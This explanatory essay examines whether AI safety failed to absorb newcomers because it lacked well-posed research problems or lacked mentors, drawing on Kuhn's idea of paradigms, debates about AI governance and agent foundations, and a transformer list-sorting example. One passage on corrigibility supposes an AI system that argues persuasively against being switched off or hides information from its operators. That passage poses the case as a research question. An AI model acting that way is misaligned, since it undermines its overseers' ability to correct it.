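# Did AI safety lack good problems for newcomers, rather than mentors?

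## What does it mean to say that AI safety could not absorb new researchers?

AI safety is the field of research and policy work aimed at preventing artificial intelligence (AI) from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Alignment research is the technical work within the field on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. A few nonprofit institutes did most of the early work in the 2000s, and universities and AI companies joined later.

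Agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability are two kinds of alignment research that come up often below. Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on what goals, agency and reasoning are. Much of it comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and it typically produces definitions or theorems. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers look inside the network, for instance by switching off a few artificial neurons and recording how the answer changes. This makes it part of empirical alignment research, which uses experiments on existing AI models.

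In *How to turn money into AI safety?*, the alignment researcher Charlie Steiner (2021) wrote that he had heard donors had money they wanted to spend on AI safety but could not place. He thought there was no shortage of talented people, but only a few organisations did this research, and each took on only a few new people. He traced a newcomer's path from first interest to a salary and found bottlenecks at almost every stage: few graduate courses on the subject, few professors able to guide a student, internships that took up their hosts' research time, and grantmakers without the staff to look closely at an unknown applicant. Steiner said he was no expert on funding or organisations and invited corrections, so his post is better evidence of what people in the field believed than of how many places there were for newcomers.

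### Two explanations

According to the missing-mentors explanation, the field had problems to work on but could not absorb newcomers because experienced researchers had too little time to supervise them. A new hire without a track record needs guidance from someone who knows the work and whom the organisation trusts, and giving that guidance takes time from that person's own research. On this account, an organisation can grow only as fast as its senior people can train others, and new organisations appear only when some of the people they train leave to start them. Steiner gave himself as an example in the comments. He had questions about the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 that he had no time to test, and he estimated that he could supervise about one person in testing them.

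On the missing-problems explanation, AI safety could not absorb new researchers because it had too few well-posed problems. Even a senior researcher with time to mentor would have had little definite to give a newcomer, because nobody had worked out which questions to ask or how to divide the large ones into parts that separate people could pursue. Carrick Flynn argued this about AI policy research and John Wentworth about technical alignment. People who accept this explanation therefore take an interest in research agendas, which set out what problems to work on, why they matter and what methods to use, and in open-problem lists, which are published sets of unsolved problems that others can take up.

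Both explanations concern absorbing newcomers, which means giving them useful research work that they can keep doing, inside an organisation or independently. A field can attract, train or hire people without absorbing them. A popular book can attract thousands of readers to a subject, and a course can train several hundred of them, without there being any work for them afterwards. A funder can pay someone's salary for a year and get back work that no other researcher uses. Conversely, a student with no employer has been absorbed if he or she settles a question that others needed settled and then finds another to work on. Counts of applicants, course graduates and staff are therefore only indirect evidence about absorption.

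### Well-posed, tractable, legible

A problem is well-posed if a competent person can see how to start on it and others can tell whether it has been solved. It is tractable if a researcher can make progress on it with the methods and time available. It is legible if people outside the small group working on it can understand and judge it.

A problem can be well-posed for decades before it is tractable. In the first half of the eighteenth century, astronomers tried to derive the moon's observed motion from Newton's laws. The laws were explicit, and anyone competent could check an answer against existing observations. But according to the historian Thomas Kuhn in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), every attempt failed until 1750, and some astronomers proposed changing the law of gravitation instead.

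Curing cancer is a legible problem that may be intractable. Everyone understands the goal and why it matters, but Kuhn used it as an example of a pressing problem that might have no solution.

The opposite case is a problem that a researcher can solve but a funder can't evaluate. Suppose a mathematician sees how to prove a theorem about when a physical system counts as having a goal, and can finish in three months. A grantmaker with an hour to interview her can't check the proof or her reasons for thinking the theorem bears on AI, and her application looks much like one from somebody who is confused. Steiner expected a lot of promising but hard-to-evaluate work to survive only inside research organisations, where colleagues can judge one another over months.

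Legibility depends on the audience. *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Wei Dai, 2025) divides safety problems by whether company leaders and government policymakers can understand them. Dai adds that problems these leaders cannot understand are more likely to be obscure to researchers and funders too, who then neglect them. One of his examples, in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, is the need for AI systems to be competent at philosophy before people rely on them for safety research. A commenter on the earlier post suspected that many of the neglected problems were neglected for good reason. That suspicion is hard to dispel case by case, because an outsider who cannot follow a problem also cannot tell whether it has any substance.

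### Kuhn on how a science gives people work

Alignment researchers borrowed the word "pre-paradigmatic" from Kuhn's book to describe their own field. They also borrowed its theory of why some fields have work for large numbers of people.

Before Newton, students of light disagreed about what it was. Some thought that bodies emit particles of light, others that light is a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and others that the medium interacts with something the eye sends out. Each school emphasized the observations that suited its theory and explained the rest with ad hoc additions or left them for later. With no shared beliefs to rely on, each writer on optics rebuilt the subject from its foundations and argued with rival schools as much as he studied light. Kuhn considered these writers scientists and thought they made real contributions, but he called the overall result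 "something less than science". Such a field is pre-paradigmatic, meaning that its workers don't share concepts, methods or standards for judging results.

Electricity is his best example of the way out. In the early eighteenth century there were almost as many views of electricity as important experimenters. One group thought of it as a fluid, so several members tried to bottle it, which led to the Leyden jar, a device that stores charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar was the strongest argument for his theory, and most electricians accepted the theory even though it could not account for every known case of repulsion. They then stopped arguing about fundamentals. They could tell which experiments were worth doing and built special equipment for them.

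Kuhn called an achievement of this sort a paradigm, and the research that follows it normal science. In a 1969 postscript, he distinguished two senses of "paradigm". It can mean all the beliefs, values and techniques that a scientific community shares, or a single solved problem that others use as a model for solving the next.

Normal science is mostly what Kuhn called mopping up: measuring the facts that are revealing under the paradigm, bringing theory and observation into closer agreement, and working out the theory where it is still vague. This occupies most scientists for their whole careers. Kuhn compared the problems they work on to puzzles. A puzzle must have an assured solution. Pieces mixed from two jigsaw boxes don't test skill, because they may never fit together. A puzzle also needs rules about what counts as a solution and which steps are allowed. A child who arranges jigsaw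 pieces into a pretty pattern hasn't solved the puzzle. Scientists working under a paradigm choose problems that they can assume are soluble, so when a project fails, colleagues blame the researcher rather than nature.

Kuhn's account of paradigms also suggests how a field absorbs new researchers, though he was not writing about recruitment. A physics student learns from textbooks until the third or fourth year of graduate school, then starts research where the textbooks stop. By then the student can find a question that someone of ordinary ability can expect to answer, and colleagues who will agree on whether the answer is right. A paradigm yields well-posed problems in bulk, and people who could never have founded the field can solve many of them. Writers on optics before Newton had no such supply, so to contribute they had to rebuild the subject from its foundations, which few people can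 do.

Kuhn's history suggests that a school can find work for its own members while the wider field still disagrees, so it only partly supports the idea that a field needs a paradigm to employ many ordinary researchers. He wrote that the fluid theory of electricity did for the small group that held it what Franklin's paradigm later did for all electricians: it pointed to experiments worth doing. In AI safety, a research agenda can play the same role, and may keep a dozen people busy whether or not anyone outside the group accepts its premises.

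A commenter on Steiner's post went further, arguing that the lack of a paradigm was a reason to take in more people. If nobody knows the right approach, the commenter reasoned, many people should explore different directions, and they don't need a supervisor or a standard textbook, which might narrow the search. Wentworth agreed on a small scale but warned that, with large sums of money and no agreed measure of success, people would try to impress funders. Kuhn's example of the electricians partly supports the commenter. At least two experimenters arrived at the Leyden jar independently, but Kuhn doubted that anyone exploring at random would have found it, because the idea of bottling electricity came from people who already believed it was a fluid.

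### Does the account fit AI safety?

*Pre-paradigmatic*, by the agent foundations research group Dovetail, gives the usual case for the label. According to Dovetail, researchers in agent foundations, and in alignment more widely, have no generally accepted set of concepts, theories and methods, though they agree on a cluster of phenomena and problems for which they want a paradigm. Dovetail phrases many of its own research problems as finding definitions or removing confusion, which explains how a field can agree on its problems and still have few to give newcomers. Researchers may all agree that "agency" needs a definition without any of them knowing what would show that a proposed definition is the right one.

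Even researchers who accept the label disagree about what to do next. Some think that researchers in such a field should spend much of their effort explaining their concepts to each other until a common framework emerges. Others answer that this misreads Kuhn, and Kuhn's text supports them. He wrote that paradigms gain their status by being better than their competitors at solving "a few problems that the group of practitioners has come to recognize as acute". Franklin won over other electricians by explaining a device that needed explaining. An alignment researcher following his example would find a problem that rival schools also think is important, then solve it with their own methods. This is hard for a newcomer, who would need methods worth testing and enough knowledge of several schools to find a problem they share.

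A more basic objection is that alignment researchers overrate Kuhn's scheme. The *Thomas Kuhn* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Kuhn's book extraordinarily influential but also controversial, and Kuhn argued from historical cases, without a measure of "paradigm" that others could apply to new data. He studied sciences that aim at discovery, in which rival schools could disagree even about what counts as an explanation. AI safety aims to build an AI system that is good for people, so its researchers agree far more about ends than about means. The Apollo programme might therefore be a better model than eighteenth-century physics. Theories of artificial agents may also turn out to be as untidy as biology, in which case much of the work would come after researchers share a rough general picture.

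Kuhn exempted medicine, technology and law from his account of how professions form, because they exist to meet an outside social need. He also remarked that scientists are free to choose problems they expect to solve, while engineers and many doctors must often take on problems because they are urgent, whatever tools they have. AI safety is like engineering in this respect.

The engineering comparison is a weaker objection to the missing-problems explanation than it first seems. Large engineering projects can employ thousands of ordinary workers without a scientific revolution because they divide the job into parts with specifications, and a part with a specification is a well-posed problem. Steiner touched on this when he rejected the idea that every new research group needs a single vision from its leader. Such a vision suits problems that break easily into a hierarchy of parts, as in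 engineering, and he thought AI safety had not reached that stage. Even if we set Kuhn aside, it still matters whether anyone knew how to divide the work.

Within alignment, researchers most dispute the label "pre-paradigmatic" when it is applied to mechanistic interpretability. Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, argued that the field has had a paradigm from the start, inherited from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the older study of simple neural networks. This paradigm included the idea that a network represents things and the method of disabling a part to learn what it does. Tan (2024), in *Mech interp lacks good paradigms*, had taken the opposite view. He cited a thought experiment in which an investigator uses the same method on a microprocessor, which engineers understand completely, and learns nothing about how it is built. The two positions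 are closer than their titles suggest. Sharkey called the inherited paradigm unfortunate, thought that the field had entered a crisis, and allowed that someone who sees interpretability as a branch of machine learning could fairly call it pre-paradigmatic. When Adam Shai, a commenter, asked what a typical researcher should do differently depending on the answer, Sharkey was not sure that it made much difference.

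His history of the field is more informative about absorption than the label is. Around 2023 interpretability researchers took up sparse dictionary learning, a method that breaks a network's internal activity into a large set of patterns, or "features", only a few of which are active at once. The method had faults, such as underestimating how strongly a feature is active, and a burst of papers tried to correct them. Those faults were puzzles in Kuhn's sense, definite enough for many people to work on in parallel, and they appeared while the field still had no satisfactory definition of a feature. Researchers also still disagree about what the work is for. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that judging it by measured usefulness crowds out work aimed at understanding.

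## Who argued that problems, not mentors, were missing?

Carrick Flynn argued in September 2017 that AI policy lacked good problems for newcomers, rather than mentors. He had been the main recruiter at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research institute at the University of Oxford, for more than a year. He also managed its programme on AI strategy, the study of how humanity can best handle the transition to advanced AI. According to his Brookings profile, he was also the founding Assistant Director of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) at Oxford. Flynn thought the people who wanted to enter the field were astonishingly talented, but he told them that a large majority could not contribute directly yet.

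Flynn attributed this mainly to the questions, which he called "entangled and under-defined". Strategists wanted to know whether it would be safer for one actor or several to control advanced AI, how open AI research should be, and how to prevent an arms race. The answers depend on one another, and no existing discipline has methods that settle them. He coined the term "disentanglement research" for separating such questions and stating them so that others can study them.

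Ben Garfinkel, who commented on Flynn's draft, gave the example of working out the plausible ways AI could develop and what each would mean for policy. AI might improve piecemeal, as industrial technology did during the Industrial Revolution, or it might jump from roughly its present level to far beyond human ability. Several well-known writers had argued about this for years, but concepts such as "recursive self-improvement" were so vague that they had trouble explaining their positions to each other. With a good taxonomy of scenarios, Garfinkel wrote, people could say that a policy would help in scenarios A and B but not in C. An economist or lawyer could then study one policy in one scenario without first forming a view on the whole future of AI.

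Flynn expected disentanglement to produce tractable questions first. Research on those questions would then produce a strategic direction, followed by policy recommendations and jobs for the people who would carry them out. He thought that anyone who advanced disentanglement could create work for "dozens or hundreds" of others. Until then, he wanted most policy work to wait. He didn't know whether intellectual property law for machine learning should be tighter or looser, or whether there should be a national AI laboratory or strict liability for AI accidents. He considered premature recommendations dangerous because laws are hard to reverse and arms races are easier to start than to stop. He trusted only three recommendations: fund safety research, commit to the common good and avoid arms races. He tentatively added a fourth, for joint research projects between governments.

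The second shortage he described was institutional capacity. FHI alone had to fill four operations posts within a few months, other organisations had similar gaps, and the lack of administrators made it harder to build research groups. One reviewer of the draft thought the two shortages were connected, because nobody could know which institutions to build until more of the foundational questions had been answered.

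Flynn said almost nothing about supervision, but his description of the missing skill suggests that more supervision would have helped little, because a mentor can't easily teach a skill that nobody can describe. He thought that disentangling was a rare aptitude, only weakly related to other talents, and that the one good sign of it was having already done it well. He had tried it himself and failed. He could recognise good examples, above all the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, but could not explain how anyone produced them, and his best advice was to read around, find a topic and "do magic". His account also implies that questions were scarce because few researchers could produce them for everyone else.

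Flynn had seen the applicants first-hand, so he is a better witness than most. But he didn't say how many FHI turned away or why, and some of his reviewers doubted that disentanglement was so central. He thought the main disagreement was about how many concrete questions were already available, how much answering them would help, and whether it was better to answer those or to produce new ones. If many good questions were already available in 2017, newcomers must have lacked something else.

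### The replies to Flynn

One commenter objected that conceptual work was the wrong way to find the questions. AI strategy depends on governments, companies and academic communities, and the commenter suspected that complex organisations are best understood from the bottom up. The commenter, who had experience of the medical establishment, wrote that if ten smart outsiders drew up a complete set of hypotheses about it, most would be nonsense that someone with years in the field could refute in minutes. The commenter therefore thought newcomers should join the relevant institutions, or make contacts in them, even if they had to start on less important issues. Both Flynn and the commenter accepted that the field didn't yet know what to do. Flynn wanted people in government so that they could act once the strategy was clear, while the commenter thought people with this kind of experience were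 the ones who could work out the strategy.

Another reader was willing to try disentanglement research but couldn't tell what it was. The reader had searched the MIRI and FHI websites for the word and found nothing, because Flynn had made it up for the post. The reader asked for a list of open questions and three good examples, each summarized in a few sentences. Flynn's post named about a dozen broad topics and included Garfinkel's example, but nothing a newcomer could expect to finish. When someone else asked which existing disciplines came closest, the answer was very good analytic philosophy, with Thomas Schelling's work on nuclear strategy and Ronald Coase's in economics as further models. Both men won the Nobel prize in economics, so their example would not help a recent graduate judge whether to attempt the work.

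Another commenter proposed a low-effort way to find people with an aptitude for disentangling. Bostrom, or someone else good at it, could set an under-defined question and invite essays of a page or two. The commenter thought plenty of readers would enjoy spending an afternoon on it, and a marker could dismiss most entries after a paragraph. The commenter also complained that Flynn had described a problem and, in the same post, discouraged nearly everyone from helping with it.

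A commenter called klevanoff made the longest argument against waiting, doubting that more research would ever make the picture clear enough. Klevanoff argued that many questions in AI strategy are "wicked problems", a term from planning theory for problems that have no agreed statement and no clear point at which they are solved. While researchers waited, people less concerned with rigour would make policy and gain influence. Klevanoff, who claimed an inside view of Washington, was confident that AI would not stay neglected for long. The comment also reversed Flynn's order of events, arguing that even a rough policy proposal, once published, gives supporters and critics something to work on, whether or not anyone has disentangled the questions behind it.

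### Did AI governance grow because its questions became clearer?

Flynn's post is now labeled "No longer endorsed". He didn't add a reason, and when a commenter asked three years later for a fresh assessment, nobody in the thread answered. He may have decided he was wrong about 2017, or he may have thought the advice was out of date because the field had changed. Only the first would count against the explanation that good problems were missing.

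Later events in the field are better evidence. In 2021 Luke Muehlhauser, who led AI governance grantmaking at the funder Open Philanthropy, described a shortage much like the one Flynn described. His team was struggling to find enough good grants to make, partly because few people shared its concern for the long-term future, and partly because nobody knew which "intermediate goals", such as particular policies, would clearly improve the eventual outcome. Muehlhauser also found it hard to define research projects that would clarify those goals and that people without his team's outlook could carry out. This last difficulty is an example of missing problems, since the funder had money for outside researchers but couldn't specify what they should study.

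By then Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with veterans of the field, and he thought they might agree less on the basic questions than they had a few years before. Several people, including him, had tried to bring more clarity, but he was not sure it had worked. A commenter was surprised that anyone had tried. The commenter had seen hardly any scenario planning, tabletop exercises or even lists of plausible goals, and concluded that the work was neglected and probably feasible. The disagreement matters because more staff might be enough if the work was only neglected, but newcomers probably won't succeed where experienced people have failed.

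The shortage continued after that exchange. *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* describes a survey sent in October and November 2022 to 229 people considered knowledgeable about the long-term side of the field, of whom 107 replied. The survey was undertaken because limited strategic clarity still seemed to be a key bottleneck, five years after Flynn had said much the same.

In April 2023, Muehlhauser (2023) listed goals he tentatively favoured in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, including licences for developing the most capable models, tracking of advanced chips, independent safety testing and mandatory reporting of certain incidents. He published the list because many people had been asking him for policy ideas after the recent advances in AI. He recalled his earlier uncertainty and wrote that much had changed since, though he did not claim that research had settled the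 old disagreements. He cautioned that none of the ideas had received enough scrutiny, that any of them might turn out to be harmful, and that, to his knowledge, none was detailed enough for a government to adopt immediately. When Lizka (2023) reposted the list as *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy (Luke Muehlhauser)*, MathiasKB commented that he had just been complaining about the lack of good concrete proposals, and asked for a separate post on each idea.

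Demand for policy had therefore arrived before the strategic clarity that Flynn thought should come first. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* described the past year as the most consequential yet for AI governance. GovAI wrote that policymakers had awakened "quite abruptly" to the possibility that AI could transform society, and that 28 countries had met at an AI Safety Summit. A year later, it wrote that governments and AI companies had to make ever more consequential decisions under uncertainty, often without enough staff or expertise, and that demand for its own work had never been greater. In 2025 GovAI took in its largest group of year-long visitors yet. GovAI has an interest in describing demand for its work as high, and one-year visitors have not yet been absorbed by the field. Still, the timing suggests that outside events did more than conceptual progress to expand the field.

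Those events probably also supplied questions. An official who drafts a rule for general-purpose AI has to decide which models it covers, what tests developers must run and who checks the results. These questions are much narrower than how humanity should handle the transition to advanced AI, and a lawyer or engineer can see how to start on them. GovAI's researchers, for example, helped inform the code of practice that clarifies the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI. If newcomers to AI governance found work because legislators needed specific answers, a lack of well-posed problems may have been holding them back, but Flynn was wrong about where the problems would come from.

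Flynn was partly right, because some of the earlier research was useful. In 2021 Muehlhauser had singled out studies of the semiconductor supply chain by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research centre that Flynn had joined. Three of Muehlhauser's twelve ideas in 2023 were about controlling advanced chips or the large computing clusters built from them. Researchers had turned part of the vague question of how to govern AI into concrete questions about chips, which have manufacturers and can be counted.

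### Why was agent foundations so hard to enter?

In technical alignment, the same argument came up in reply to a complaint about training. Chris Leong's *Challenges with Breaking into MIRI-Style Research* (January 2022) compared the routes into machine learning alignment research and agent foundations. Newcomers to machine learning could study good introductory materials, take a master's and then a PhD, often with a scholarship, and submit papers for peer review. Those who dropped out could use much of the same knowledge in a well-paid industry job. Agent foundations offered almost none of this. MIRI no longer seemed to run internships or its workshops for computer scientists, and it published much less than before for fear that some results might be dangerous to share, a policy Leong supported. Newcomers could post their ideas on a forum, but upvotes partly reflected popularity and meant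 nothing to outside employers.

The field's small size made these problems worse. General training programmes concentrated on machine learning and might have no one able to judge agent foundations work, and collaborators were hard to find. Leong estimated that a typical entrant would need three to twelve months of savings. Three months might be enough for someone who had already done most of the reading and made substantial progress, but applying for a grant could add another month or two. An entrant who failed would be left with knowledge that few employers wanted. Leong found this odd when AI safety had a great deal of money and MIRI hadn't bothered to hold its annual fundraiser.

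In a long reply to Leong, a commenter, apparently the independent alignment researcher John Wentworth, accepted nearly all of his facts but traced the obstacles to the research itself rather than to faults in the pipeline that takes people from first interest to a research job. The research was pre-paradigmatic. Researchers in agent foundations did not know which concepts to apply or which skills to teach, and they had no shared foundations for explaining their work to one another or shared standards for evaluating it. The commenter thought that if they simply picked some, they would probably pick the wrong ones.

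The reply then explained the complaints on this basis. There was no PhD in the subject because nobody knew what the course should contain. Industry had no standard jobs for people to wait in because employers had no standard set of skills to recognise. Papers would not solve the problem of credibility, because most people in agent foundations thought that most of the others were taking the wrong approach. Approval by reviewers would therefore create a false impression of quality. The work was lonely because people who start from different concepts have trouble collaborating.

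Much of this restates the missing-problems explanation, since a field without known methods or shared standards has few well-posed problems. If the commenter is right, adding internships would only bring more people to the point where they had to invent their own problems.

As evidence, the commenter wrote that MIRI had run internships and workshops and "the yields just weren't that great", at least in new theorists. This counts against the missing-mentors explanation, because experienced researchers did give time to newcomers and few new theorists resulted. But the commenter gave no numbers and didn't say how long the internships lasted or how much supervision they included. A workshop is also a poor test of mentoring, because a few weeks is too short to produce many finished researchers. Doctoral students usually work with a supervisor for several years.

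Another commenter's experience suggests that MIRI had not tried anything like a doctorate. The commenter had urged people at MIRI to set up an apprenticeship modelled on a PhD, but they showed little interest. The commenter could only guess why. MIRI might have disliked academic ways of working, preferred to hire a few people who had already proved themselves, or lacked the organisational energy. It might also have felt that educating people would take too much time, which is the missing-mentors explanation. The commenter also knew several people who were interested in agent foundations and felt adrift, and thought this was a waste of talent.

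That commenter also doubted that useful skills were as hard to identify as the long reply implied. Academics already worked on decision theory, causal inference, computational complexity and other mathematics close to MIRI's interests, and in one case studied the same mathematical objects as MIRI under a different name. Sabbaticals for established academics and scholarships for students might bring some of them in. If this is right, agent foundations had at least some problems that a trained mathematician could start on, and needed better contact with such people.

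In the long reply, the commenter also defended the obstacles as a form of selection. People who do pre-paradigmatic research must find their own concepts, decide which skills to learn and explain how they judge results. A newcomer who has to find a way into the field without help is already practising this. The commenter reasoned that a smoother route would let in people who couldn't do this.

Leong answered that some of the obstacles select instead for having savings or happening to live in the San Francisco Bay Area. This seems right for part of his list. Paying rent for six months without a salary doesn't test whether a person can do this research, though designing one's own course of study may. A funder could cover the rent and still leave people to design their own courses, but it would have trouble judging the applicants.

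Leong also pointed to philosophy, which trains people despite deep disagreement by showing them a wide range of views, in the hope that some students will be inspired even if every view is wrong. The long reply agreed that the pipeline could be better, and its author was working on the problem. But it insisted that nobody had ever trained people at scale to build their own paradigms, so copying the degrees and career paths of established sciences would fail. By the end, the two agreed that newcomers needed help but differed over how much of it could come from ordinary measures such as money and courses.

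Someone else in the discussion blamed the culture of the forum where agent foundations researchers published. Pre-paradigmatic research can involve finding everything wrong with another researcher's paradigm or proposing a useful new one, and in this commenter's experience the forum rewarded criticism far more. The commenter compared this to crabs in a bucket pulling each other down. A newcomer who learned the field from such discussions would get much more practice in criticism than in finding a problem to solve. The commenter advised people who wanted to enter pre-paradigmatic research not to focus on engaging with MIRI or collecting votes.

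### Could someone simply write easier problems?

If newcomers lacked problems, the obvious remedy was for experienced people to write some. *AI safety technical pipeline does not teach how to start having novel thoughts*, an undated page on Issa Rice's wiki, begins by observing that new people read books and posts, join discussions and hope to pick up original thinking "by osmosis". The page links to three guides to doing research, all by the MIRI researcher Abram Demski, who seemed to be the only person writing on the subject. Newcomers who stayed and worked on agent foundations would probably produce nothing useful.

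Rice's page proposes a list of easy open problems. One model for the list is GitHub, a website for collaborative software development, where project leaders often mark small tasks as suitable for beginners. The other is the kind of problem a PhD supervisor gives a first- or second-year student. A second proposal on the page concerns mentorship and says only that Rice has no solutions.

In both models, good problems depend on experienced people. A beginner's task on GitHub is useful because someone who knows the whole program has checked that a newcomer can do it. A supervisor likewise chooses a student's first problem from long experience of what is feasible and worth knowing. With a list of problems, experienced researchers can do this part of a mentor's work once for many readers, which saves their time but doesn't remove the need for them. They must also be able to tell in advance which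 problems are easy, and it was doubtful that they could in agent foundations.

*The role of academia in AI Safety* (PabloAMC, 2022) applied a similar idea to established academics, arguing that alignment should become a respected academic field with concrete problems and peer-reviewed papers. PabloAMC accepted that the main bottleneck might be a lack of experienced researchers able to mentor, and suggested defining subproblems better to get round this. Universities already have many senior researchers who know how to supervise. PabloAMC thought some of them cared about AI safety but stayed away because its problems were too vague. Clear subproblems would let them start work and then train students. If so, a shortage of problems was helping to cause the shortage of mentors, and an organisation would miss this if it only checked how much time its supervisors had.

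Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, replied that everyone would like alignment to have well-defined problems and accepted methods, "but you can't just wish that into existence". He said the field was pre-paradigmatic only to the extent that researchers were still looking for the right paradigms, and that it already had some well-defined problems. His reply is a fair answer to PabloAMC's remark that researchers should "get over" the lack of a paradigm. It has less force against the narrower proposal to spend more effort defining subproblems, because a task can be hard and still get too little effort.

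Jaime Sevilla suggested that the people already worried about AI risk were good at finding the right problem, while academics were good at solving problems that someone else had defined. He thought the AI safety community should therefore aim to produce research agendas, benchmarks and problem statements. His model was the ImageNet Challenge, a public contest in which programs had to recognise what was in a large set of pictures. Academics then built AlexNet, the neural network that won the contest in 2012 by a wide margin. Entrants didn't need to persuade the organisers that their approach was promising, because every program's error rate was measured on the same pictures.

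Byrnes doubted that academics had this advantage. He thought that mechanistic interpretability had been well-defined for at least two years, yet Chris Olah and his collaborators at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic had made a disproportionate share of the progress. Sevilla answered that academics had developed several of the best-known methods in interpretability more broadly, but conceded that they still needed persuading to work on alignment. If Byrnes was right, a well-posed problem was not enough to attract the academics PabloAMC hoped for.

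Others questioned how many alignment problems could be made concrete without changing them. Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher, answered PabloAMC's request by pointing to his paper, which listed several dozen project ideas and was one of the open-problem lists that researchers were beginning to publish. He warned that some of its directions were less concrete than others, and said it was easier to start on making AI systems honest than on "value clarification". Simon Skade feared that academics would choose subproblems they could finish quickly and avoid the central difficulties, a criticism that Wentworth later made of the whole field.

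Lukas Gloor agreed that brilliant, original thinkers should produce ready-made questions for other researchers if they could, but he doubted that it was possible. If the concrete problems were too diluted, people would solve them and wrongly conclude that alignment was easier than it is. He thought that in a pre-paradigmatic field, anyone who could usefully simplify the problem might already have done the hardest part. He expected breakthroughs to come from one person or a small, close group, with only occasional help from a larger group working through a list of problems.

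PabloAMC replied that people always solve complicated problems by breaking them up, and that even MIRI sometimes simplified. MIRI had asked readers to imagine a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to factories and laboratories, whose only task was to make as much diamond as possible. It precisely defined diamond as carbon atoms each bonded to four others, and set aside all questions about human values. The example was meant to illustrate that nobody knew how to program a computer to pursue such a goal, so a newcomer who took it up would still have had no idea where to begin, even though the goal is far clearer than "make AI safe".

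## How could a shortage of problems hold a field back, and how would it differ from a shortage of mentors?

A newcomer to research needs a question, a first step, a method, feedback on whether the method is working, and someone who can recognise a result. A written problem statement can supply some of these to anyone who reads it. The rest has to come from a person, usually an experienced researcher with other work to do.

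In a field with money and applicants but few well-posed problems, a newcomer reads for some months and then has to make up a question. Making up a good one takes knowledge of the field that the newcomer doesn't have yet, so the question is probably too large, or someone has already tried it. The newcomer can't tell from the question when an attempt has failed, and so carries on. The write-up persuades some readers and not others, a grantmaker can't tell whether the work was good, and the funding ends. In a field that is short of mentors instead, the newcomer can find a good question in an afternoon, but a mistake made in the second week goes unnoticed and ruins the next ten weeks of work.

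### Two problems a newcomer might receive

One vague problem is defining what it would mean for an AI system to accept correction. A system might let its operators switch it off but argue persuasively against it every time. Another might accept any change to its goals but hide information that would lead its operators to make one. It isn't obvious whether either system accepts correction. A newcomer could start by collecting cases like these, writing a mathematical definition, or experimenting on a chatbot, and experienced researchers would disagree about which to do. After a month the newcomer might have a definition but no way to test whether it is right. If a critic points to a case it handles badly, the newcomer has to guess whether to repair the definition or start again.

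A much more specific problem is to explain how a very small neural network sorts a list of numbers. It comes from a list of open problems by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. *Interpreting Algorithmic Problems*, an online table of part of that list, marks it as a beginner's problem and gives it one line, with the name of the task and the format of the data: an unsorted list, a separator, and the same numbers in order.

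Qi and Zhong worked on it during a four-day machine learning bootcamp in January 2023. They trained one-layer transformers, stripped-down versions of the networks behind chatbots, with about 15,000 adjustable parameters each. In the simplest version, no number appeared twice in a list. They found that the network filtered out every number that wasn't larger than the one it had just produced, then produced the smallest of the rest. Given the list 7, 2, 9, 4, it would follow 4 with 7. They examined the network's weights and found support for this explanation. Numbers larger than the current one influenced the output most, the influence was generally stronger for the smaller of these, and each number mainly raised its own chance of coming next.

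Qi and Zhong could also check much of their work without a supervisor. One network sorted every list in their first tests, so they generated a million more and found two it got wrong. Another did worse than they expected, and they guessed it was mixing two methods. When they tried a version that couldn't use the numbers it had already produced, which should have removed one of the methods, it sorted every test list correctly. They still weren't certain they had fully explained the weaker network.

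The problem statement gave them a question and a first step, which was to train a network on data in the format shown. Nearby entries in the table refer to Nanda's study of a network that does modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. A beginner can copy its methods, much as Kuhn's scientists modelled their work on a solved problem. The test lists gave feedback, and anyone who knows the methods can rerun the experiments and judge the result.

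Two people at a bootcamp can't show what an average newcomer would achieve, and they may have had help from tutors. But those tutors need not have been alignment researchers. Ryan Kidd (2023) of MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers with alignment researchers, noted in *Parallelizing AI alignment research* that bootcamps of this kind can run at scale because they rely on machine learning tutors, who are plentiful.

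There was also more to study on the subject after the four days. Two years later, *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025) examined how the parts of a one-layer network divide up the work as it learns to sort. One author had a research fellowship and the other was independent.

### What does a problem statement leave out?

Most research problems take much longer than four days. In *How To Choose A Subproblem*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical alignment research nonprofit, describes mentoring juniors who have won medals in mathematics olympiads but have never worked on a problem for more than ten hours. They would quickly solve 400 one-hour problems, but they struggle with one that takes 400 hours. Nobody can write out all 400 steps in advance, so juniors have to learn to cut a 20-hour problem from the large one, and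 then one-hour problems from that.

Some of this can go into a written guide. The ARC researcher advises juniors to ask a simpler question, ask the same question about a simpler system, or collect basic facts, preferably by drawing a graph. A clear problem statement also helps once work has started. With a vague one, juniors have trouble telling whether they are making progress, and anyone they ask for help may start on a different project.

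Advice on when a junior should give up is harder to write down. The ARC researcher thinks an advisor should ideally make this judgment, because people find it hard to be objective about their own chances and beginners don't want their first project to fail. Giving up too late can waste months or years. The researcher might have spent a whole doctorate on a bad problem if not for a chance conversation with a postdoc. Someone else solved that problem about four years later, and the researcher had not been on the right track. The postdoc was not the researcher's supervisor, so a well-informed outsider can sometimes do this part of a mentor's job.

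Mentors also know things that nobody has written down. Kidd argued that they help juniors avoid predictable mistakes and give them quick, reliable feedback. He thought alignment had little "ground truth" to check ideas against, with mechanistic interpretability as a possible exception, so this help matters more there than in most sciences. A junior working on how an AI could accept correction may need a mentor to point out the kind of errors that Qi and Zhong could find themselves by generating more lists.

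Research taste, the ability to choose promising problems and scope them without constant guidance, takes longer to acquire. A beginner commenting on Nanda's (2025) guide, *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, asked how to tell in advance whether a question would break new ground or confirm something obvious. Nanda answered that this was a matter of research taste, which improves with time, and that beginners should not care about it at first. His guide advises them to extend an existing paper or take a problem from a mentor instead.

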